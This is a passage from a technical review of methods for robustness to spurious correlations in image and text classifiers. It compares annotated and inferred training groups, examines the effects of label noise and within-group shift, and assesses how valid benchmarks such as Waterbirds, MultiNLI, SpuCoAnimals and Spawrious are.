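| 0.44 | 78.8 ± 1.0 | 76.7 ± 2.3 | 79.8 ± 3.6 |
| 0.71 | 75.8 ± 0.8 | 73.2 ± 0.8 | 78.4 ± 1.9 |
| 1.12 | 61.9 ± 5.9 | 67.1 ± 4.6 | 77.6 ± 2.1 |
| 1.43 | 52.6 ± 2.6 | 53.0 ± 1.6 | 71.4 ± 2.1 |

SupER's lead over ERM grows from 1.0 to 18.8 points as the test data become less like the training data. JTT is no better than ERM on three of the four versions.

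Spawrious, a set of dog images with misleading backgrounds, allows a comparison with annotated groups. Averaged over its six subsets, worst-group accuracy was 64.9% for ERM, 68.3% for Group DRO and 82.9% for SupER. Group DRO did better than SupER on the easiest subset. On the hardest, SupER scored 79.9% and Group DRO scored 49.9%, slightly below ERM.

CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, so SupER has access to far more information than Group DRO. Such access doesn't guarantee good results, since GALS, which also uses a vision-language model, scored 55.0% on Waterbirds-100% and 50.0% on the hardest version of MetaShift. Word choice also matters. Replacing "dog" with "animal" lowered SupER's worst-group accuracy on Spawrious by 4.8 points on average.

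To and colleagues propose prototypical ensembles, which need neither a vision-language model nor a named category. They tested the method on Living17, NICO++ and ImageNetBG without group labels, and report improvements over earlier methods under attribute generalization. But they train the ensemble's classifiers on class-balanced samples of the validation set, using the same data splits as Yang and colleagues. In those splits, the NICO++ validation set includes the combinations withheld from training, so the classifiers can learn from examples of the supposedly unseen groups.

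Other recent tests have a milder form of this problem. In the 2026 MetaShift split, all 81 validation images show a shelf, as the test images do. The same paper uses a NICO++ subset of foxes and wolves in which two contexts, autumn and dim, are absent from training. It puts 15% of the images from those contexts in the validation set. Anyone who selects a model on such data has used examples of the new groups, even if the network never trained on them.

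## Whether annotated groups are the right upper bound

Researchers usually treat accuracy with annotated groups as an upper bound for methods that infer groups. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025), a study of training on small subsets of a dataset, describes balancing by annotated groups as an upper bound because it uses attribute labels that the other methods lack. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) calls Group DRO with the true annotations an "oracle", but reports that its own inferred groups sometimes do better.

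That result is less strange given that Group DRO uses whatever groups it is given, whether or not they are related to the model's errors. The best way to measure how much the choice of groups matters is to change the groups while keeping the data and the method fixed.

### Fifteen groupings of the same data

A model for diagnosing chest X-rays inspired the main experiment of this kind. The model was more accurate for one sex than for the other, and balancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that men's and women's images differed in how often they showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model had learned to treat as signs of disease. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, accuracy was equal for both sexes.

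*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) recreates this situation in four datasets. Each example has a class $Y$, an attribute $A$ that predicts the class only in training, and a second attribute $S$. In the X-ray dataset, the class is whether there is fluid around the lungs, $A$ is whether the image shows a pacemaker, and $S$ is the patient's sex. $A$ matches the class in 95% of the training examples with $S=0$ and 80% of those with $S=1$. In the test data, all eight combinations of $Y$, $S$ and $A$ are equally common. The other datasets are versions of MNIST (handwritten digits), CelebA and CivilComments.

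ERM relied heavily on $A$. On the X-rays, its accuracy fell from 89.8% on validation data, which had the training correlation, to 65.9% on test data, which did not. Validation accuracy also differed by 11.6 points between the sexes, so a developer would naturally try to balance the sexes.

Alloula and colleagues tested four methods. Two, Group DRO and resampling (RWG), reweight the data. The others are DomainInd, which trains a separate output layer for each subgroup, and CFair, which makes the features of different subgroups more alike. They tried 15 groupings with the reweighting methods and 12 with the others. They report a total of 306 models, although this design with four datasets and three random seeds would need 660.

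The table shows results for the two reweighting methods, averaged over the four datasets. Accuracy is for the value of $S$ on which the model does worse, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between the two values. These test subgroups are the same no matter which groups the method trains on.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy on worse $S$ subgroup | Gap between $S$ subgroups |
|---|---|---|
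| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| $S$ | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| $S$ and class | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Class | 69.6% | 7.7 |
| $A$ | 69.6% | 7.4 |
| Four random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| $A$ and class | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| $A$ and class, each group split in two at random | 77.8% | 4.1 |
| Two groups: fits the correlation or does not | 77.2% | 4.0 |
| $A$ and class, with 50% label noise | 74.1% | 5.6 |
| $A$, $S$ and class | 79.2% | 2.0 |

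Grouping by $S$ and class was no better than random groups, even though the labels are correct and the model treats the two subgroups differently. Grouping by $A$ and class ignores $S$, but it raised accuracy on the worse $S$ subgroup by 7.4 points and halved the gap.

The gains are much clearer than the losses. Alloula and colleagues stress that a bad grouping can be worse than no correction, and in individual experiments with the reweighting methods, bad groupings lowered the AUC by up to 0.08. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) In the averages above, however, bad groupings lowered it by only about one point, with standard deviations of about two points. Alloula and colleagues also tuned the settings for ERM and reused them for every method, so part of the loss may come from settings that suit ERM better, particularly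 as Group DRO is known to need stronger regularization.

DomainInd and CFair benefited less overall, but the pattern was similar. Training DomainInd with groups based on $A$ raised the AUC by 0.07 on the X-rays, while training CFair with groups based on $S$ lowered it by up to 0.14 on the digits.

### Why balancing the wrong groups changes nothing

Reweighting can change only how much each group counts, not the mix of examples inside it. Alloula and colleagues therefore asked how close each grouping could bring the training data to the test data. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If $P^w_j$ is the share of cell $j$ after reweighting, and each of the eight cells makes up one eighth of the test data, the divergence is

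$$\text{KL}(P_{\text{test}} \,\|\, P^w) = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} \ln\big(8P^w_j\big)$$

The two classes are mirror images, so four rows describe all eight cells. Each percentage below applies to one cell in each class. An "exception" is an example that goes against the correlation.

| Cell | Training data | Balanced by $S$ and class | Balanced by $A$ and class | Balanced by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
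| $S=0$, fits the correlation | 23.75% | 23.75% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| $S=0$, exception | 1.25% | 1.25% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| $S=1$, fits the correlation | 20% | 20% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| $S=1$, exception | 5% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| KL divergence | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |

The four groups formed by $S$ and class each already contain 25% of the training data. Balancing them leaves the data unchanged, so the pacemaker remains as predictive as before. The same is true of balancing by class, by $A$ alone or by $S$ alone.

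Balancing groups defined by $A$ and class raises the exceptions from 12.5% to 50% of the data, so $A$ no longer predicts the class overall. Alloula and colleagues attribute the remaining divergence to a new correlation between $S$ and the class, but $S=0$ makes up 37% of both classes after balancing, so the two are uncorrelated. However, $A$ is still linked to the class within each value of $S$. The original correlation holds for 73% of examples with $S=0$, but for only 36% of those with $S=1$. These two links cancel in the full dataset, but a model that can see both $A$ and $S$ could still use them. Balancing all eight cells removes them.

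(The paper defines the divergence in the opposite direction, which would give 0.344 for the training data and 0.098 after balancing by $A$ and class. Its published values match the direction used here, and the argument is the same either way.)

This divergence correlated strongly with test AUC, at 0.73 to 0.97 depending on the dataset and method. However, the 15 groupings fall mostly into two clusters, one at 0.527 and one just above 0.11, so the correlation shows that groupings based on $A$ and class beat the others but is little evidence of whether small differences in divergence matter. Calculating the divergence also requires knowing the test distribution, which a developer usually doesn't know.

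The choice of groups can also matter in model selection. Alloula and colleagues trained JTT and selected models using different groupings of the validation data. On CivilComments, the AUC was 0.831 when they selected by $A$ and class and 0.786 when they selected by $S$ and class, compared with 0.805 for ERM. On the X-rays, selecting by all eight cells gave 0.682, below ERM's 0.740. The smallest cells each make up 1.25% of the 3,225 images, or about 40 images, and the validation set presumably contains only a few of those. The best grouping for training may therefore be too fine for choosing a model.

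In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a subgroup's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%. On one set of chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was about the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. On a set of skin images, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning data contained none from that source. Neither a subgroup's rarity in the earlier training data nor low initial accuracy on it reliably predicted how much adding more data from it would help.

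They propose that the benefit depends on how far apart the pretrained model places the subgroups in its features. They prove that when only the last layer is trained and the subgroups' features are nearly the same within each class, changing the subgroups' shares of the training data can't greatly change the differences in accuracy between them. A balancing method would therefore gain little from correct labels for such subgroups.

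### When the labels are noisy

Whether human annotators' mistakes matter depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Alloula and colleagues found that Group DRO and resampling began to lose accuracy when noise in the labels for $A$ and class exceeded 10%, but still beat ERM at 50%. In the averages above, about half of the gain over ERM remained.

That is less impressive than it sounds. According to their appendix, they added noise by replacing a share of the group labels with labels drawn from the original group proportions. With 50% noise, resampling then produces an even mixture of the original and the balanced data, so half of the correction remains.

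In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) used a harsher kind of noise that switches an attribute label to the wrong value. Suppose 95% of examples fit the correlation and annotators switch 5% of the labels. The apparent minority then contains 95% of the true exceptions and 5% of the majority. Each of these is 4.75% of the data, so half of the examples that the method treats as exceptions actually fit the correlation.

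For two equally common classes, let $\pi_0$ be the true share of each minority group, $p$ the noise rate and $\pi_p = (1-p)\pi_0 + p(\tfrac12 - \pi_0)$ the share that the noisy labels suggest. After balancing by the noisy labels, each true minority group makes up

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\pi_p} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4(\tfrac12 - \pi_p)}$$

of the data. With clean labels this is 25%, as intended. With $\pi_0 = 2.5\%$, it falls to 12.6% at 5% noise, 8.2% at 10% and 4.7% at 20%. At 50% noise it is back to 2.5%, and the method does nothing.

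Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily to that of ERM as the noise in the attribute labels approaches 50%. The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear classifier with squared loss, and groups whose features have symmetric distributions of the same shape. To test this on real data, they retrained the last layer of a network on half of the validation set, with noise added to the attribute labels. Their own method, RAD-UW, ignores those labels. It trains a heavily regularized linear model, treats the examples that model misclassifies as the minority, and upweights them, much like JTT applied to the last layer.

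| Worst-group accuracy at each noise level | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, groups subsampled | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 78.8 |
| CelebA, groups reweighted | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 |
| CelebA, RAD-UW | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| MultiNLI, groups subsampled | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| MultiNLI, groups reweighted | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 |
| MultiNLI, RAD-UW | 68.5 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 68.5 |

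With clean labels, annotated groups beat inferred groups by 2.6 points on CelebA and 5.8 points on MultiNLI. At 10% noise, inferred groups are ahead on both. At 5% noise, the method of Stromberg and colleagues falls between the two annotated methods on both datasets, although they state that it wins at that level. On MultiNLI, 10% noise removes nearly all the benefit of the annotations, since retraining without balancing scores 65.4%.

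Noise made almost no difference on Waterbirds or CivilComments. The Waterbirds validation set is already balanced within each class, so even perfect labels would change nothing. The attribute in CivilComments is also fairly balanced.

It isn't clear how often real group labels are this noisy. Stromberg and colleagues cite error rates of up to 40% in human class labels and suppose that attribute labels are similarly noisy. All their methods, including RAD-UW, used clean group labels for tuning. A developer whose only labels are noisy would probably do worse with any of them.

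Wrong class labels, by contrast, contaminate inferred groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* finds that this is especially harmful when the errors are concentrated in the minority groups. In that case, even a method designed for noisy class labels lost much of its accuracy. Whether annotated or inferred groups are safer therefore depends partly on which labels are wrong.

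### Shifts inside a correctly labelled group

Even accurate labels for the right attribute don't guarantee good results. Group DRO protects against changes in group proportions, but assumes that the data within each group has the same distribution in training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) broke this assumption for one minority group in each of three datasets.

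The group labels were correct in all three datasets, but the minority-group examples differed between training and test in ways the labels didn't record. On CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training but did in the test set. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in the test set. On a version of coloured MNIST, the minority digits were upright in training and rotated by 90° in the test set.

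| Worst-group accuracy | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, no shift within the group | 73.1 | 94.1 | 89.3 |
| Group DRO, shifted minority group | 65.9 | 91.7 | 59.8 |
| Jo and colleagues' method, shifted minority group | 71.8 | 93.7 | 72.1 |

The Waterbirds scores come from data in which Jo and colleagues had moved three misclassified species from waterbirds to landbirds. With the original labels, Group DRO scored 90.6% without the shift, so the shift would have appeared to help.

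The drop of 29.5 points on CelebA is by far the largest. Its exact size is uncertain because few blond men in the dataset wear glasses, but three other methods that use group labels also scored only 50% to 61%.

Jo and colleagues extend Group DRO by letting an imagined adversary move each example's features $z(x)$ a short distance before the method computes the loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\lVert z' - z(x)\rVert \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(\theta; z', y)\Big]$$

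Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The permitted distance is larger for small groups because having fewer examples makes it harder to predict what the group will look like later. With CelebA's original group sizes, this distance is about seven times as large for blond men as for non-blond women.

This gained 12.3 points over Group DRO on the shifted CelebA data using the same group labels, so Group DRO had not reached the best accuracy those labels allowed. But the experiment does not particularly favor inferred groups, because the training data contained no blond men with glasses, and dividing it differently could not add them.

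### What a gap of zero can mean

Inferred groups can in principle beat annotated ones when the annotated groups are irrelevant, too coarse or wrong. On Alloula and colleagues' data, a method that finds the examples a model gets wrong because it relies on $A$ would do better than one with perfect labels for $S$. XRM's inferred environments beat the human-annotated ones on ColorMNIST for a similar reason.

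An annotation can also be too crude. Some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water, but the benchmark assigns each image to only one. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, trained a classifier on the annotated validation set to estimate the probability of each background, then split each training image's loss between the groups in proportion to those probabilities. Worst-group accuracy was 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 88.7% for Group DRO with annotations of the full training set. The differences are within the error bars, so the results are evidence that estimated groups can match annotated ones, but not that they are better.

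Equal accuracy does not show that a method has recovered the annotated groups. In Alloula and colleagues' experiment, two groups (examples that fit the correlation and examples that don't) did about as well as the four groups formed by $A$ and class. So did eight groups made by splitting those four at random. Their calculations suggest that even replacing a quarter of the labels would raise the divergence only from 0.113 to 0.131 under resampling. Many different divisions of the data lead to nearly the same weights, so comparing final accuracies can't distinguish them. Researchers have to compare the inferred groups with the annotated ones directly, for example by precision and recall.

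The gap can also be zero because the annotated groups were of little use. If the annotations had recorded only $S$, a label-free method that did no better than ERM would have matched or slightly beaten the supposed upper bound.

This doesn't mean that inferred groups are usually better. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested correction methods with both true group labels and labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions a model relies on. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority groups were very small, which is where good labels would help most.

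### Keeping the groups in the test

One could object that people often choose a benchmark's groups because those groups matter to them. A hospital wants its model to work for both men and women, whatever causes the errors. A method shouldn't be able to improve its score by substituting groups on which high accuracy is easier to reach.

Alloula and colleagues agree, and say they don't propose changing the groups used for evaluation. They kept the test subgroups fixed, and the best accuracy for both values of $S$ came from training groups that took account of $A$. The groups that matter to people and the groups that help in training are separate choices, though they can coincide. They largely do on Waterbirds, because its designers annotated the correlation they had built, so the annotated groups are a reasonable reference point for both training and testing. In the X-ray case they differ,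 and a developer who balances the training images by pacemaker still needs to know each test patient's sex to find out whether the balancing worked.

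## Whether the benchmarks measure what they claim to

In Yang and colleagues' 2023 results, DFR has the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and the second lowest on NICO++. A developer who chose it for its Waterbirds score could therefore do badly on other data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the published scores across datasets and found that such disagreement is common. Methods' scores on Waterbirds correlate only mildly with their scores on CelebA, and negatively with their scores on NICO++. The scores have similar standard deviations on Waterbirds (6.2 points) and NICO++ (5.8 points), so the negative correlation isn't explained by every method doing equally well on one of them.

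Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Bell and colleagues also trained the methods themselves, and LISA, which blends pairs of examples, came first on Waterbirds with 87.0%. DFR must therefore have scored at least 4 points below the 91.0% that Yang and colleagues had reported for it after selecting models on the test set. On NICO++, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%. Averages over three runs take exactly these values if none, one or two of the runs score 40% and the rest score 33.33%, so the ranking may depend on a handful of test images.

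### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations.

- **ERM must fail on some group.** If ordinary training does equally well on every group, there is nothing to correct. They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
- **The benchmark must separate methods.** They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
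- **Similar benchmarks must rank methods alike.** They call this convergent validity. Two benchmarks are similar if spurious correlation makes them difficult to the same degree, which requires a measure of that difficulty.

A common measure of a spurious correlation is the *mutual information* between class $Y$ and attribute $A$, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

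$$I(Y;A) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) about an example's class, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The mutual information depends only on the group counts. It would stay the same if someone replaced every Waterbirds background with random noise but kept the labels, even though no network could then use the background. It would also stay the same if they replaced the birds instead, which would leave a network little but the background to go on. Bell and colleagues argue that the difficulty also depends on how easily a particular model can learn the attribute and the class.

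The standard datasets show the same problem. Mutual information, calculated from the training counts, is 0.37 nats for Waterbirds, 0.06 for CelebA and 0.03 for MultiNLI. By this measure, the correlation in CelebA is about a sixth as strong as in Waterbirds, yet ERM does very badly on blond men unless its regularization is well tuned.

### The statistic K

Bell and colleagues' alternative compares two models on the images $X$ and classes $Y$ of the worst test group:

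$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

$M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained by ERM. $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with each example's loss multiplied by $N/N_g$, where $N$ is the size of the training set and $N_g$ is the size of the example's group. The values of $K$ are presumably averages per example, because they are so small. Suppose that, on a typical waterbird on land, the ERM model gives the correct class a probability of 20% and the reweighted model gives it 75%. Then $K = \ln(0.75/0.20) = 1.32$, which is the value for Waterbirds. A negative $K$ means that reweighting worsened the predictions for the worst group.

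| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups (ERM) | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
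| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

The last column shows how quickly a benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference in $K$ grows. A value of 0.41 means that the correlation between two benchmarks' scores drops by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$. NICO++ has the lowest $K$, −0.47, but Bell and colleagues count it as valid.

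They made two of these datasets to check $K$. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and has the same $K$. Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but its attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which a linear classifier on pretrained features could not detect. Its $K$ is only 0.22. When they altered Waterbirds, $K$ rose with a stronger correlation or added noise in the birds, and fell with added noise in the backgrounds.

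Calculating $K$ requires group labels, so developers without them can't use it on their own data, and noisy labels make it less reliable. $K$ also measures only how much one particular correction, reweighting, helps the worst group. Replacing the reweighted model with Group DRO gave almost the same values (a correlation of 0.97), but Group DRO also weights the groups. Changing the learning rate or batch size made little difference to $K$ either. Bell and colleagues don't report varying the weight decay, which accounted for most of ERM's improvement on CelebA between the two 2021 comparisons. With a better-tuned ERM model, CelebA's $K$ might be considerably lower.

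Reweighting by group also corrects imbalance between the classes, which can raise $K$ even when there is no spurious correlation. The low $K$ for Animals vs. Plants suggests that this effect is small at the class proportions of Waterbirds. It may be larger on CheXpert, whose classes are much less balanced.

### Doubts about MultiNLI and ImageNetBG

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, and MultiNLI fails the third. Bell and colleagues add that their result is not a criticism of MultiNLI itself, because its creators did not design it to test spurious correlations.

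Among the four standard datasets, Idrissi and colleagues found a clear advantage for Group DRO over balancing only on MultiNLI, which is also where the gap between label-free methods and Group DRO is clearest. If MultiNLI is a poor test of spurious correlation, the case for Group DRO over simple balancing largely disappears, and part of the apparent loss of accuracy from inferring groups is also in doubt. The advantage seems real, since Group DRO was again the best method on MultiNLI in Bell and colleagues' own runs, with 75.6%, but its cause remains in question.

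However, the evidence against MultiNLI is weaker than the verdict suggests. Bell and colleagues assess its convergent validity mostly by comparing it with image datasets, whose $K$ values come from a different kind of network. They themselves leave CivilComments out of a later experiment because $K$ values from image and text networks aren't comparable. CivilComments is therefore the only proper comparison for MultiNLI, and one comparison can't show whether agreement falls with distance.

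MultiNLI's negative $K$ is also ambiguous. It could mean that the negation words do little harm, or that equal group weights are the wrong correction for this dataset. Experiments by Hill and colleagues suggest the second explanation. ERM's accuracy varies about as much between groups on MultiNLI as on Waterbirds, so the groups differ in difficulty for some reason.

On ImageNetBG, the spread across groups is only 0.65 points, so there is almost nothing to correct and the methods hardly differ. None of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested beat ERM on all of Living17, NICO++ and ImageNetBG, but the ImageNetBG scores are weak evidence that the methods can't help with unseen attributes, because methods would also score alike if there were no problem to solve. However, ImageNetBG has no background labels, so its "groups" are the nine classes. Earlier results suggest that class weights leave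 training on it unchanged. If so, the two models used to compute $K$ differ only by chance, and $K$ has to be close to zero. This version of the benchmark can't detect whether new backgrounds do harm, so the result doesn't show that they are harmless.

Bell and colleagues set no explicit pass mark for any requirement. MetaShift passes with a spread of 2.95 points across methods, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.16.

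Researchers still use most of these datasets. *Let Samples Speak*, from December 2025, tests on MultiNLI. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, from October 2026, uses coloured MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, all of which pass. Both papers use CelebA, which Bell and colleagues say nobody should use for benchmarking because its binary gender labels could reinforce views that harm non-binary people.

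### Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark

Group DRO, reweighting, resampling and CRT (which refits the last layer on balanced data) combined high worst-group accuracy with little variation across the datasets. Three of the four are forms of simple balancing. Bell and colleagues made attribute labels available throughout, so these results don't show which methods would be stable without those labels.

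They also tested choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating its $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the nearest $K$, and using whichever method performs best on that benchmark. The table compares this approach with using the method that has the best average over all benchmarks (Group DRO) or over only the valid ones (resampling). Dollar Street contains household photographs from different regions of the world.

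| Test dataset | Group DRO | Resampling | Best method on nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| ColorMNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Average | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

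The nearest benchmark gave the best choice, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets. But most of the gains are below one point and the loss on MetaShift is 7.7 points, so always resampling does slightly better on average. The averages used to choose Group DRO and resampling may include the test dataset's own scores, which would slightly favour those two columns.

With so few benchmarks, the nearest one can also be far away. CelebA's nearest neighbour is CheXpert, at a distance of 1.04. MetaShift's is ColorMNIST, at 0.62, with NICO++ almost as close at 0.65. $K$ seems more useful for explaining why two benchmarks disagree than for choosing a method.

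### SpuCoAnimals

Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) built harder datasets in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, objecting that Waterbirds has only two classes and one easy attribute, and that methods need a pretrained network to learn anything from it. When they trained networks on Waterbirds from scratch, no method did noticeably better than random guessing on the worst group. A high score on Waterbirds may therefore show that a method uses pretrained features well rather than that it can learn what a waterbird looks like.

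Their alternative, SpuCoAnimals, has 42,000 training images from ImageNet in four classes. Landbirds mostly appear on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. Typical images outnumber exceptions 20 to 1. A revised version of the paper, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023), repeats the comparison with a CLIP-pretrained network. Spare, which trains without group labels, clusters a briefly trained network's outputs within each class and then balances the clusters. All methods used group labels in the validation data for tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

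| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds, pretrained | Waterbirds, from scratch | SpuCoAnimals, from scratch | SpuCoAnimals, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 80.1 | 23.5 | 9.5 | 39.0 |
| JTT | No | 83.1 | 15.7 | 11.8 | 57.4 |
| EIIL | No | 83.5 | 45.5 | 12.9 | 64.9 |
| Spare | No | 91.6 | 50.6 | 31.2 | 61.6 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 85.7 | 50.7 | 36.7 | 67.1 |
| Group balancing | Yes | 88.1 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 69.9 |

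On Waterbirds with a pretrained model, the best label-free method beats Group DRO by 5.9 points. On SpuCoAnimals, the best one trails Group DRO by 5.5 points without pretraining and 2.2 with it. So whether inferred groups work as well as annotated ones depends on the benchmark. Group balancing did better than Group DRO on both datasets, which is consistent with the doubts about MultiNLI.

Worst-group accuracy on SpuCoAnimals is low even with group labels. For models trained from scratch, group balancing reached 41.1%, or 49.1% with data augmentation, while guessing among the four classes would give 25%. Without augmentation, group balancing also lowered average accuracy from ERM's 84.6% to 49.9%, a far larger drop than on Waterbirds.

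Joshi and colleagues took the group labels from CLIP rather than from people, matching each image to captions such as "grass background" and keeping the high-confidence matches. The labels probably contain some errors, which would make the annotated groups less useful in training and affect the test scores too. The validation set also makes tuning difficult. In the first version of the paper, it has the same 20 to 1 group ratio as the training set, which leaves 25 minority images per class and a standard error of up to 10 points in the accuracy measured on them. The revised version describes the groups as balanced, but 525 images per class can't be split into two equal groups.

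### Attributes that are slower to learn

Most label-free methods assume that a network learns the misleading attribute early, which holds in the standard benchmarks. Joshi and colleagues tested this assumption with SpuCoMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on coloured patches. They adjusted how much the position of the coloured pixels varied, because more variation makes the colour harder to learn.

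| Variation in the coloured patch | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 44.6 ± 4.1 | 82.7 ± 7.8 | 84.3 ± 1.7 |
| Medium | 44.3 ± 4.0 | 75.1 ± 24.2 | 91.4 ± 0.4 |
| High | 86.4 ± 0.4 | 32.5 ± 43.7 | 92.3 ± 0.6 |

JTT almost matched Group DRO when the colour was easy to learn, but when the colour was hard to learn, JTT was far worse than ERM on average and its results varied enormously between runs. In the hard case, no single epoch separates the minority examples from the rest, so the errors are a poor guide to the groups.

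The effect was milder on more realistic images. SpuCoSun has four kinds of scene, each usually shown with its own kind of object. In the easier version this is a single object, such as a golf ball in recreational scenes, and in the harder version it is one of three related objects. Making the attribute harder to learn lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 63.5% to 55.8% and Spare's from 66.3% to 62.2%, but EIIL's rose from 64.4% to 65.9%. On the harder version, EIIL was 4.0 points behind group balancing and slightly ahead of Group DRO, which reached 65.5%. The revised paper overstates the difference when it describes EIIL as far behind methods that use group labels.

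The revised paper also reports that the difference between average and worst-group accuracy grows with the number of groups, from at most 5 points with four groups to 18 with SpuCoSun's sixteen. Chance alone should produce some of that increase. If all twelve minority groups had a true accuracy of 70% and each were measured on 250 test images, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 65%.

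Poor tuning can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) introduced UrbanCars, which has several planted shortcuts, and found that reducing a model's reliance on one increased its reliance on others. When Joshi and colleagues tuned the methods carefully on UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 23 points and by as much as 37, with group balancing reaching 82.7% and Spare 80.5%.

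### Spawrious

For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. The classes are equally common, so class balancing can't help. In the one-to-one version, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other, and the remaining images use a background shared by all breeds. At test time, the breeds appear on other breeds' backgrounds. In the many-to-many version, each pair of breeds is matched with a pair of backgrounds. In its hard setting, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds.

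The table shows accuracy on the test set for a pretrained ResNet50.

| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, hard | Average of all six settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 80.6 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 |
| CORAL | 89.7 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 68.0 | 77.5 |

The six methods that Lynch and colleagues tested all scored 98% to 99% on data with the training correlation, but none reached 70% on the hard many-to-many setting. Group DRO's low score is weak evidence about the value of annotated groups in general, because its groups here are the two training environments, and both contain the misleading correlation. The test set's combinations of breed and background are also absent from training, so exact breed and background labels wouldn't help Group DRO much either.

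Later methods do better. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) reports that, among the methods it compares, only two variants of its own method exceed 80% average and 60% worst-group accuracy on the hard many-to-many setting. SupER, which uses CLIP, also does far better than Group DRO on the hardest subset. Group DRO still does very well on the easy one-to-one setting.

### Disagreement in 2025 and 2026

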